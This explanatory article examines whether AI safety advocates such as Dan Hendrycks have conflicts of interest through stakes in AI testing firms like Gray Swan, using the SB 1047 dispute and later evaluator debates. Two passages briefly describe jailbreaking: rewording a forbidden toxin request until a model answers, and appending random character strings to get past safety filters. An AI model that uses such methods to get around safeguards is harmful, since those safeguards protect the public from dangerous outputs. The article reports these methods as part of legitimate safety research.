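# Financial stakes of AI safety advocates in evaluation and red-teaming companies

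## The 2024 dispute over SB 1047 and Gray Swan

AI safety advocates press governments and companies to guard against severe harms from artificial intelligence, including biological misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to help make or spread a harmful biological agent. Meanwhile, a small industry of companies has grown up that tests AI systems for paying customers. Some advocates have founded, advised or owned shares in these companies, and critics argue that this gives them a private stake in the rules they ask for.

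The best-known dispute of this kind began in July 2024 and concerned Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The Center's lobbying arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models. Hendrycks was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety and security products. Within days of the company's public launch, people were accusing him of a conflict of interest. He announced before the end of July that he would give up his stake. The legislature passed the bill in August, and the governor vetoed it in September.

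A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. A town councillor voting on a cleaning contract has an actual conflict if she owns part of a company that is bidding for it. The conflict is potential if her company is not bidding but may do so next year. It is apparent if she sold her shares last month but residents still believe she owns them, which gives them reason to doubt her vote.

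The private interest in the Gray Swan case was equity, meaning part ownership of a company. Someone who holds 5 per cent of a company worth $2 million has a stake worth $100,000, which doubles if the company's value doubles. A shareholder gains from whatever brings the company customers, including a new law. Divestment means selling or giving up such a stake.

The dispute also depended on what kind of testing a company does. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One example is a set of virology exam questions used to find out how much a model knows about dangerous pathogens. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. For example, a hired tester might reword a forbidden request for a toxin recipe until the model answers it. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer has met a stated standard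 or followed its own safety plan. If a company has promised to test every model for biological risks before release, an auditor checks its records to see whether it did.

### The bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. He told a committee that he and his staff had begun talking to people in AI research and policy in early 2023. In September 2023 he filed an "intent bill", a detailed outline published ahead of the full text, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

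Few companies would have fallen under the bill. The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation. Wiener told the committee in July 2024 that models of the size he had in mind did not exist yet but soon would.

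The harms in view were very large ones. The bill defined "critical harm" as any of the following, where a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone makes or uses;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or do $500 million or more of damage;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
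- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This matters a good deal for biological weapons, because harm from a model that merely repeated a textbook would not have counted.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a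 safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued over violations. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would have overseen parts of the scheme. The bill barred members from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, but this rule did not apply to the people who campaigned for the bill.

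This describes the bill as it stood in late August. In July, when the dispute broke out, the bill still provided for a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, listed the changes made by a later round of amendments. Lawmakers dropped the Division and the penalty of perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the looser and more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". They also added penalties for auditors who misrepresent their findings. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated.

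### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, while a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs the bill, helps to prepare it and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth movement with just over a thousand members; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group interested mainly in the public computing cluster that the bill would also have set up.

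The Fund and the Center are separate legal bodies. The Center is a 501(c)(3) organisation (Center for AI Safety, 2025), a US charity that may do only limited lobbying. Hendrycks founded it and is its executive director. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, described him as a leading advocate on the dangers of AI, including bioweapons. He had advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since 2023 for a dollar a year and no equity. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, the article at the centre of the dispute, wrote that the Center had received about $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement.

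The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, by contrast, is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which may lobby as its main activity. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile drawn from the Fund's tax filing for 2023, lists its formation date as July 2023. The Fund took in $718,870 that year and had two employees. The filing names Hendrycks as unpaid president, so at least in 2023 he held that title in the lobbying arm as well as the top post in the charity. The tax authority received the filing only in November 2024, after the dispute was over.

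The Fund was created partly because of Wiener. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that policymakers, including Wiener, had been sending the Center inquiries, and that the Center wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work. He added that Wiener had asked the future sponsors to help fill out his intent bill.

Accounts differ on how much of the bill's text came from the Center's side. Calvin said that the Fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Pirate Wires, the online outlet that published Gorrell's article, said the Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Some months later, Goldman wrote in *Fortune* that Hendrycks had personally played a big role in drafting it. Calvin's account of who made the final decisions is compatible with the sponsors having supplied much of the wording, and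 no public drafting record shows how much they supplied.

### July 2024

The California Assembly Judiciary Committee took up SB 1047 on 2 July 2024 (*Agenda*, 2024). Hendrycks was one of two main witnesses in favour. He introduced himself as an AI researcher and director of the Center for AI Safety, and said that its "sister organization" was a co-sponsor of the bill. He described his research, including an evaluation called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which he had built with the data company Scale AI. He argued that technical work alone would not be enough, and that the bill's requirements on safety testing, security and transparency would give companies strong reasons to put safety first.

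His statement did not mention Gray Swan, which had not yet launched. In his opening instructions, the committee's chair had asked additional witnesses for their names, organisations and positions on each bill, but not for their financial interests. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposed the bill, volunteered that he had co-founded four companies, three of which were commercialising AI in some form.

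Hendrycks founded Gray Swan with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who later joined OpenAI's board, and others. The company worked without publicity until mid-July, when it launched with two products, a tool for testing models called Shade and a language model called Cygnet that was built to resist attack. By then it had won a British government contract worth about £129,000 for work on safeguards and on measuring what models can do in cyberattacks.

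Accusations circulated on the social network X almost immediately, and Hendrycks was answering them there by the next day. He wrote that offering the audits described in SB 1047 was "not the intention or the plan for Gray Swan AI", and that as an advisor he had no part in any such work, at that company or elsewhere. He also distinguished the audits the bill required from the testing of models.

Gorrell's article followed within the week. It listed Hendrycks's roles as head of the Center, public champion of the bill, witness before the committee, and co-founder of a company whose tools developers might buy if the bill became law. Gorrell concluded that there could be "a significant conflict of interest" and called Hendrycks's replies on X "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst".

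One copy of the article is dated 19 June 2024, but the publisher's own copy (Pirate Wires 2024) is dated 19 July. The June date must be a mistake, because the article describes the 2 July testimony as a past event. The July date also fits the rest of the chronology. It was a Friday, so the "Tuesday" on which Gorrell says Gray Swan launched would be 16 July, and the "Wednesday" of Hendrycks's replies would be 17 July.

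The outlet later attached two corrections. The original version had wrongly stated that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate the outside auditors. The corrected version says only that the bill allows third-party audits and compliance partners. The error mattered to the argument because a testing company would have benefited more from a friendly regulator if that regulator could pick auditors.

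The other correction concerned the order of events involving Wiener, the Center and the Fund. After Calvin contacted the outlet, the editors added a step: Wiener contacted the Center, the Center set up the Fund, and Wiener then asked the Fund to co-sponsor. The editors' note is slightly muddled, because it also reports Calvin as saying that the Fund was created *after* Wiener raised co-sponsorship. The dates favour the editors' sequence, though they do not prove it. Wiener's conversations began in early 2023, the Fund existed by July, and the intent bill he wanted help with appeared in September. Under either order, Wiener first contacted the Center before the Fund, its lobbying arm, existed.

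Hendrycks's title was a smaller point of contention. Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while on X he called himself an advisor, and Gorrell drew attention to the difference. In a statement a week later, the company also called him "one of our advisors", under a headline about its "founding team". *Fortune* later called him an investor. These descriptions can all be true, since a founder may hold shares and take an advisory post. But a reader who saw only "advisor" would have had little reason to think he owned part of the company.

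On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) published *Gray Swan's Statement on SB-1047 and Our Founding Team*. The company said it took no position on the bill, would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and had a business model that did not depend on the bill. It also said it was not an AI compliance auditing company and would not become one. The statement announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake to "avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid advisor without equity. In the terms defined earlier, the company conceded an apparent conflict but denied an actual one.

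Hendrycks also announced the decision on X. According to Goldman's summary of his post, he would divest from Gray Swan and continue his work there as an unpaid advisor. The company's statement did not give the value of the stake, the date of the transfer, or the recipient of the shares. A much-repeated figure of $20 million for the stake is wrong. It comes from *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which first said that Hendrycks had given away AI company equity worth about that much. A footnote then corrected the claim, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Whether divestment settled the matter while he stayed on as an advisor depends on what such remedies are supposed to achieve.

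### Passage and veto

The affair caused the bill no further trouble. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Astral Codex Ten account gives slightly different tallies, but the margins are wide in both. According to that account, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after the amendments.

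Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The letter does not mention Hendrycks, Gray Swan or the sponsors' finances, so the governor's stated reasons do not connect the veto to the dispute.

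Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier models after the veto. Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which the California State Senate described in a press release as a way to write into law the safety commitments developers had already made voluntarily.

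## The charge that safety advocates are creating their own market

Gorrell's article concerned one man, but its reasoning applies to anyone who campaigns for AI safety rules while holding an interest in a company that tests AI systems. Critics say such people are creating their own market. In the strongest version of this argument, an advocate tells legislators that AI models could soon help someone make a biological weapon, and they respond by requiring developers to test for that danger. Few organisations know how to run the tests, and the advocate owns part of one. He therefore profits from the law, helps decide what counts as a safe model, and has a reason to keep describing the danger as grave. Outsiders will struggle to check his claims, because publishing the details of a biological test could help an attacker.

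This accusation combines three claims, about money, power and exaggeration, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The financial claim is that a law requiring companies to buy tests enriches the owners of testing companies. To establish it, a critic would have to show that the advocate held a stake in a testing company during the campaign for the law, that the company sold or planned to sell something the law required, and that developers would have bought less of it without the law. Ownership is usually easy to document, but the effect on sales is much harder to show because some developers pay for outside testing voluntarily.

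Critics also claim that advocates gain power when their tests become the standard. If regulators treat one group's test as the measure of safety, that group can influence which models reach the public, even if it earns no money. Evidence for this would be a law, official guidance or a contract that names the test, along with signs that its designers control how others apply it or that rival tests cannot qualify. Popularity alone would be weak evidence, since researchers often adopt a test simply because it is useful.

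The claim about exaggeration is the most serious, because if it were true, legislators would be acting on bad information, but it is also the hardest to prove. An alarming statement from someone with a financial interest is weak evidence of exaggeration, since a person who sincerely believed in the danger would say the same thing and might well start a company to reduce it. A critic would need to compare what the advocate said before and after acquiring the interest, or the advocate's estimates with those of equally informed people who have nothing to gain.

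Even informed people disagree about what test results show about the risk of biological weapons. In January 2024 OpenAI released a study of whether its models increase that risk and reported little effect. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, called the paper misleading, according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*. The suspicion in that case was that OpenAI, which sells the models, had understated the risk.

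### The argument against Gray Swan

In his Pirate Wires article, Gorrell made the claims about money and power. He did not accuse Hendrycks of overstating the danger.

Gorrell began with Hendrycks's role in SB 1047, which went beyond testifying. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long thread explaining and defending it. The thread linked to a page, paid for by the Center's lobbying arm, that urged visitors to contact their legislators. Gorrell then argued that the bill would create a market, because developers would need tools and services to comply with it. Gray Swan had been building safety tools in private during the same months, and its first two products seemed well suited to that market. Gorrell concluded that Hendrycks stood to profit from demand he had helped create.

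Hendrycks replied on X that critics were confusing two kinds of audit. He said the audits in the bill would be like the work of the accounting firm PwC, checking whether a developer had done what it said it did. The other kind would judge whether the testing was good enough.

Gorrell answered that a firm like PwC can only check existing records, and that a tool like Gray Swan's Shade would produce them. On this account, a developer might buy Shade to meet its duty to test and then pay an accountant to confirm that it had tested, so Gray Swan would earn money because of the bill without auditing anyone. This is the best argument in the article, and it holds despite Hendrycks's denials and the outlet's later correction about who would choose the auditors. Gorrell also pointed out that a company with no "intention" or "plan" to offer audits could later decide to offer them.

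Gorrell also argued that Gray Swan could benefit from its closeness to regulators. Its contract with the British government, which he valued at about £129,000, arguably put it in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain and sell into the resulting market. In California, regulators and customers might prefer a supplier whose co-founder had helped draft the rules. If the company's assessments became best practice, Gorrell wrote, its founders would control both the standard for a safe model and the means of enforcing it.

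The roles and the contract are facts, but the rest is inference, as Gorrell mostly acknowledges by writing that the products "could be well-positioned" and that Hendrycks "could stand to benefit". Gorrell names no developer that planned to buy Shade because of the bill, no official who proposed to adopt Gray Swan's tests, and no British bill that the company supported. The contract shows that the company had dealings with a government, but also that it could win work without a law that forced anyone to buy. The work concerned safeguards and cyberattacks, so it does little to connect the company's income with warnings about biology.

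### Bootleggers and Baptists

Opponents of AI regulation often explain such cases with a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, tried to explain why costly and clumsy rules survive. He had at first assumed that regulators made mistakes which economists could correct. But when he began reviewing proposed federal rules in 1976, he found that many regulators understood economics quite well, and that some companies feared losing rules that cost them money. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition, while the public believes that the rules serve only the public interest.

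Yandle's example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought such ventures succeeded best when they addressed a widespread public concern, as alcohol was. The theory therefore does not imply that the Baptists are wrong about the problem.

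Sixteen years later, Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting social regulation needs the support of "two distinctly different groups". He added that bootleggers care more about the details of a law than its principle. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. He found the same pattern in the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices for cleaning smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did the producers of dirty coal, whose cleaner rivals had lost their advantage.

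Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied the theory to AI in June 2023, a year before the Gray Swan dispute. His essay on the firm's website, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), at first treats the two groups as separate. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors.

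He then wrote that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. He described AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers as a profession whose members are "paid to be doomers".

Andreessen only partly anticipated the charge against Hendrycks, because he wrote about salaries and grants and did not mention shares or testing companies. His test is also too broad. It would discredit a salaried toxicologist who warns about a chemical, anyone an AI company pays to praise AI, and a venture capitalist who argues against regulating technology. His evidence was a set of links. The writer Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, followed one to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits of AI and some causes for concern. Jacobs called it a lie to say that anyone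 had paid them to attack AI. Andreessen conceded that impugning people's motives was not enough, and he went on to argue against their views directly.

Merging the Baptists and the bootleggers changes Yandle's theory considerably. Baptists are useful to bootleggers because legislators can see that the Baptists have nothing to gain. An advocate who owns part of a testing company loses that credibility as soon as people learn about the shares, and Hendrycks gave up his stake nine days after Gray Swan's launch. A law also benefits a testing company by sending it customers, rather than by removing competitors as it does for a bootlegger.

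In 1999 Yandle described a kind of bootlegger closer to the critics' picture, commercial interests "in Baptist costumes", such as corn growers who defended a subsidy for ethanol by presenting the fuel as a remedy for global warming. The growers had the commercial interest before they took up the cause. Hendrycks, by contrast, was already leading the Center and its lobbying arm in 2023, a year before Gray Swan launched a product. This order of events makes it unlikely that he took up the cause to sell the product, though it does not show that his stake did not affect his judgement.

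Critics could check the charge using Yandle's point about details. He observed that a company with a patent on a technology will want a law that requires that technology, rather than one that only sets a result to achieve. By the same logic, a testing company that shaped a law for profit would favour clauses that suited its own product. But SB 1047 left each developer to write its own testing procedure. Gorrell came closest to finding a favourable clause when he stated that a state agency would designate the auditors, but the outlet withdrew that statement.

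### The precedent of the algorithm auditors

The mixture of advocacy and business that critics object to appeared in algorithmic auditing before the fight over catastrophic risk began. Algorithmic auditors check software that makes decisions about people. In a typical audit, they test whether a hiring tool favours men over women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, recommended that auditors disclose key parts of their findings, and that they be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited themselves.

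By December 2023, New York City had passed a law requiring audits of hiring and promotion software for racial and gender bias. That month a group of auditors, academics and campaigners launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). They planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. Founding members included Shea Brown, chief executive of BABL AI, and Gemma Galdon-Clavell, chief executive of Eticas. Both companies sell bias audits, as IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry* noted, and the association hoped to help shape the auditing policies that companies would have to follow. Galdon-Clavell compared unaudited AI systems to vaccines that have not gone through clinical trials.

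Brown's position resembled the one that critics later attributed to Hendrycks, but with a more direct link to a legal requirement. A case study on the British government's website, *BABL AI*, describes the company's audits of hiring tools and states that its auditors hold a certificate for New York's bias audit. Brown was thus openly selling a service that a city required while helping to lead a body that wanted a say in future rules. Werner (2023), in *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association*, announced the new body on the company's website and closed by inviting readers to ask about the company's services. BABL AI (2024) later called the association a "trade association" in a press release.

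The association's rule, as Semafor paraphrased it, was that auditors must answer only to the public or a regulator, and may not have financial ties or other conflicts of interest with companies that may be their clients. Read literally, this would forbid the client fees that firms like BABL AI depend on, so the rule presumably refers to other ties, such as shares. On either reading, it governs the auditor's relationship with the company under audit, and would not prevent auditors from campaigning for laws that require audits.

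Their advice may still have been good. *Code & conduct* (2024), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, found that independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams, though it also found no agreement on what makes an auditor independent. In early 2024, Axios reported that the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, saw commercial opportunities in AI auditing, and that KPMG was already developing a service. A law requiring audits would therefore have sent money to firms that had taken no part in warning about AI. This weakens the charge that advocates were creating a market for themselves alone, although an advocate who owned a small company could still profit from a small share of that market.

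### The charge in 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, brought the claim about exaggeration into national politics. On a podcast in May 2025, he accused the AI developer Anthropic of turning legitimate concerns into sensational headlines, citing its warnings about biological weapons as one example. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him as saying that the concerns went beyond any evidence and that "there is an agenda here". In October he accused the company of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve those it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark argued for simple rules with thresholds that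 would protect start-ups.

Sacks was accusing a developer that might gain from rules its smaller rivals could not afford, so his charge fits Yandle's original theory better than the case against Hendrycks does. But he asserted that Anthropic was exaggerating and then inferred an agenda from that. In the remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, he did not compare Anthropic's biological warnings with the estimates of experts who had no stake in the company. He also faced questions about his own interests. In July 2025 Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors, announced a $22 million investment from his fund, Craft Ventures. Its press release mentioned his White House post, according to a Croatian news report, tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Sacks had said that he and the fund had sold most of their AI holdings.

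In 2026 the charge spread to evaluators. That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Sacks responded on X that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), asserted these ties without naming any investor, employee or payment.

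The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, made the claim about power at greater length. Its article *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* described the evaluators as like-minded members of San Francisco's AI safety circle. *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, published later the same month, predicted a class of "permanent gatekeepers" who would shut out auditors with different premises. It also conceded that most of these people are "genuinely sincere" about the risk, which largely abandons the idea that they exaggerate for gain. The remaining complaint is that a group with shared beliefs is acquiring authority. Those beliefs could well bias the group's tests, but they are not a financial interest.

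The claim about money also fits these evaluators poorly. Most of them are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and nonprofits have no shareholders to enrich. Their staff do draw salaries, and their managers may want the organizations to grow. A critic could therefore still use Andreessen's argument about people who earn a living from warnings, but that complaint is weaker than the one about Hendrycks's equity.

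Some advocates, however, have said that they want to create a market. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against set safety criteria. They wrote that the bill was important partly "because it creates a market" for independent oversight. They argued that most people who understand the safety of advanced models work for the companies that build them, and expected the market to draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field. They named METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the organisations that already had much of the expertise. Andrew Freedman heads an organisation called Fathom and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University; the article mentions no stake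 in a verification business. A critic alleging self-dealing would also have to show that they expected to profit from the market.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A critic could fairly say that the signatories were asking to write the rules of their own trade, and strict standards can keep newcomers out. But they also asked AI companies to give several evaluation groups access to their models and to rely on evaluators who disclose their conflicts of interest. Evaluators who wanted the market to themselves would have had little reason to make those requests.

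## The defence: conviction, scarce expertise and stakes given up

Defenders of advocates such as Hendrycks reply to critics that these people already feared a danger, founded companies to reduce it, and acquired their financial stakes as a result. Gray Swan gives a similar account of its own origins. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, a company announcement of a $40 million investment, Link (2026) wrote that Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, now the chief executive, had studied how AI systems fail under attack for over a decade before turning that research into products. Gray Swan has commercial reasons to tell this story. Hendrycks's published papers are a better test of whether concern came before ownership, because they are dated.

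### Belief before ownership

A reader of the Astral Codex Ten essay on SB 1047 explained in the comments why it matters whether the conviction or the self-interest came first. If someone plans a highway through your house and you then start defending a rare frog in the nearby woods, you may truly care about the frog, but your neighbours will suspect that you care more about the house. The reader had in mind the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which worried about its members' jobs before it took up catastrophic risk. Hendrycks would escape this suspicion if he had been writing about AI risk before he acquired his financial stake.

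In September 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warned that malicious people might use machine learning for cyberattacks or to assist research on "novel weapons". It also named biosafety as a field that needed better ways to detect unusual and possibly hazardous activity. The following June, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) listed weaponization among the hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Its example was drug-discovery software that had proved useful for chemical weapons. The paper acknowledged that people often thought existential risk from AI improbable, and argued for preparing anyway.

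Hendrycks had been warning in print about the misuse of AI for more than a year before Gray Swan existed. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the Bosnian edition of a profile of the company, and *Gray Swan Ai*, a page by Madrona, one of its investors, both put its founding in 2023. According to Forbes, the idea for the company came from Kolter and Fredrikson's discovery that year that adding a string of random characters to a request could get it past the safety filters of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

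The dates support Hendrycks less on biology. The early papers mention weapons briefly, among many other hazards. *The WMDP Benchmark*, which describes the test he later discussed before the Assembly committee, appeared in March 2024, after Gray Swan's founding. Its stated purpose was to reduce existential risks from the use of language models to develop biological and cyber weapons. A critic could say that his interest in biology grew once he had something to sell. But widely used chatbots had appeared only at the end of 2022, which gave every researcher in the field a new reason to ask what information about pathogens such systems could provide. Gray Swan also grew out of work on getting past safety filters in general, so it did not need customers to worry about biology more than about other kinds of misuse.

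The dates also don't settle whether Hendrycks already had a stake when the campaign for a law began. The Center's lobbying arm dates from July 2023 and Wiener's intent bill from September, but the sources for Gray Swan give only a year. Well before then, in the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors had written that regulators could set higher and less intrusive standards if researchers had already created "ready-made safety solutions". A defender can read this as a consistent programme of building the tools and then asking for the rules. A critic can reply that Hendrycks understood early on how closely the markets for tools and for rules would depend on each other.

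Prior conviction explains why someone starts a company, but it doesn't prevent a financial stake from biasing their judgment later. A founder who began out of sincere fear will still lose money if new evidence makes the danger look smaller, and he may examine that evidence more harshly than he would without the shares. He need not be dishonest to do this, and he may not notice it.

### Few people can run the tests

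A more practical defence is that expertise is scarce. Legislators who want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen need to ask people who have tested models, and many of those people own, advise or work for testing companies. If legislators refused to hear from them, they would be left with the developers' own staff, who have a larger financial stake, and people who have never run a test.

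Some of the claims about scarcity come from people with a financial stake. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, which explains why the firm invested in Gray Swan, describes the founders as working at an intersection that "almost no one else" occupies. Fredrikson gave a more useful account to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. He said that fewer people were now able and willing to attack the most advanced models, because testers have to set up whole simulated environments for AI agents rather than trick a chatbot into a forbidden answer.

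In the same interview, though, Fredrikson said the best performer in the company's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for it. He thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. So training can relieve part of the shortage. The shortage of biologists is probably harder to relieve. A lawyer may find the wording that gets a model to discuss a toxin, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answer would help anyone make it. Gray Swan mainly sells skill at breaking safeguards, which does not supply that judgement.

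Legislators need expert knowledge, but an expert can supply it without owning shares. The best evidence is Hendrycks's own career, since he has advised AI companies without holding equity in them. He gave up his Gray Swan shares but stayed on as an unpaid adviser. That November he took a similar post at Scale AI, and told Goldman that he had no equity there or in his other advisory roles. He said the job paid $12 a year, twelve times as much as his role at xAI.

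This answer has a drawback, because experts need an income. Someone with a secure salary elsewhere can advise a company for $12 a year, while an independent tester may need the company's fees. Outside funding can also create its own conflicts of interest. When Hendrycks joined xAI in 2023, VentureBeat reported that the Center for AI Safety got over 90 per cent of its funding through Open Philanthropy. A charity that depends on one funder has reason to stay close to that funder's view of the danger. But if a new law makes a testing company ten times more valuable, an expert's shares in it rise accordingly, unlike a salary or fixed fee. Experts can give up those shares without leaving the field.

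### The $20 million

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended Hendrycks by pointing to what he had given up. When Hendrycks had to choose between his shares in his company and campaigning for SB 1047, he gave up the shares. Someone who supported the bill to enrich his company would have kept them, so the choice is some evidence that Hendrycks valued the bill more.

How much Hendrycks gave up is much less certain. After readers objected to the $20 million figure, Alexander added the footnote that attributes it to the xAI shares Hendrycks says he declined. The footnote describes the Gray Swan stake as worth far less.

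For the xAI offer, the footnote relies on Hendrycks's word and gives no date, number of shares or valuation. Reports about the company's finances make the sum believable, though they don't show that anyone made him the offer. In July 2023 Semafor reported that Musk had made nine-figure promises to leading AI researchers, so $20 million would have been modest. *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023) described a December 2023 filing which showed that the company had raised nearly $135 million. By May 2024 investors valued it at $18 billion, according to *Elon Musk’s $6 billion xAI fundraise shows he’s serious* (Kahn, 2024). At that price, $20 million would have bought about 0.1 per cent of the company.

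Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan is even harder to value, because the size of his holding is not known and the company had only just launched when he gave it up. Almost two years later it raised $40 million, and Forbes put its value after that round at $200 million. At that valuation a 10 per cent holding, for example, would be worth $20 million, so he may have given up more than Alexander's footnote implies, though nobody in July 2024 could have known what the shares would be worth. Gray Swan also said only that he would "divest". If he sold the shares at a fair price, he lost only their future growth.

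One of Alexander's readers also objected to his calling the critics "trolls", because they might have been pointing out a real conflict, and powerful people often turn out to have a private interest in what they promote. This seems right, since Gray Swan itself thought the appearance of a conflict was serious enough to act on. Another reader complained that Hendrycks had divested only after people caught him. He did divest only after the criticism, which makes the divestment weaker evidence of his character, because he was under pressure and risked losing credibility if he kept the shares. But "caught" is too strong, since the company's website had listed him as a co-founder.

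His refusal of xAI shares reflects better on him, because he seems to have turned them down before anyone attacked him over the bill. He told Time that he took no xAI equity to avoid conflicts of interest. But this also shows that he understood the problem, which makes it harder to explain why he chose to hold Gray Swan shares during the campaign. The most likely explanation is that he believed what the company later said, that its business did not depend on the bill.

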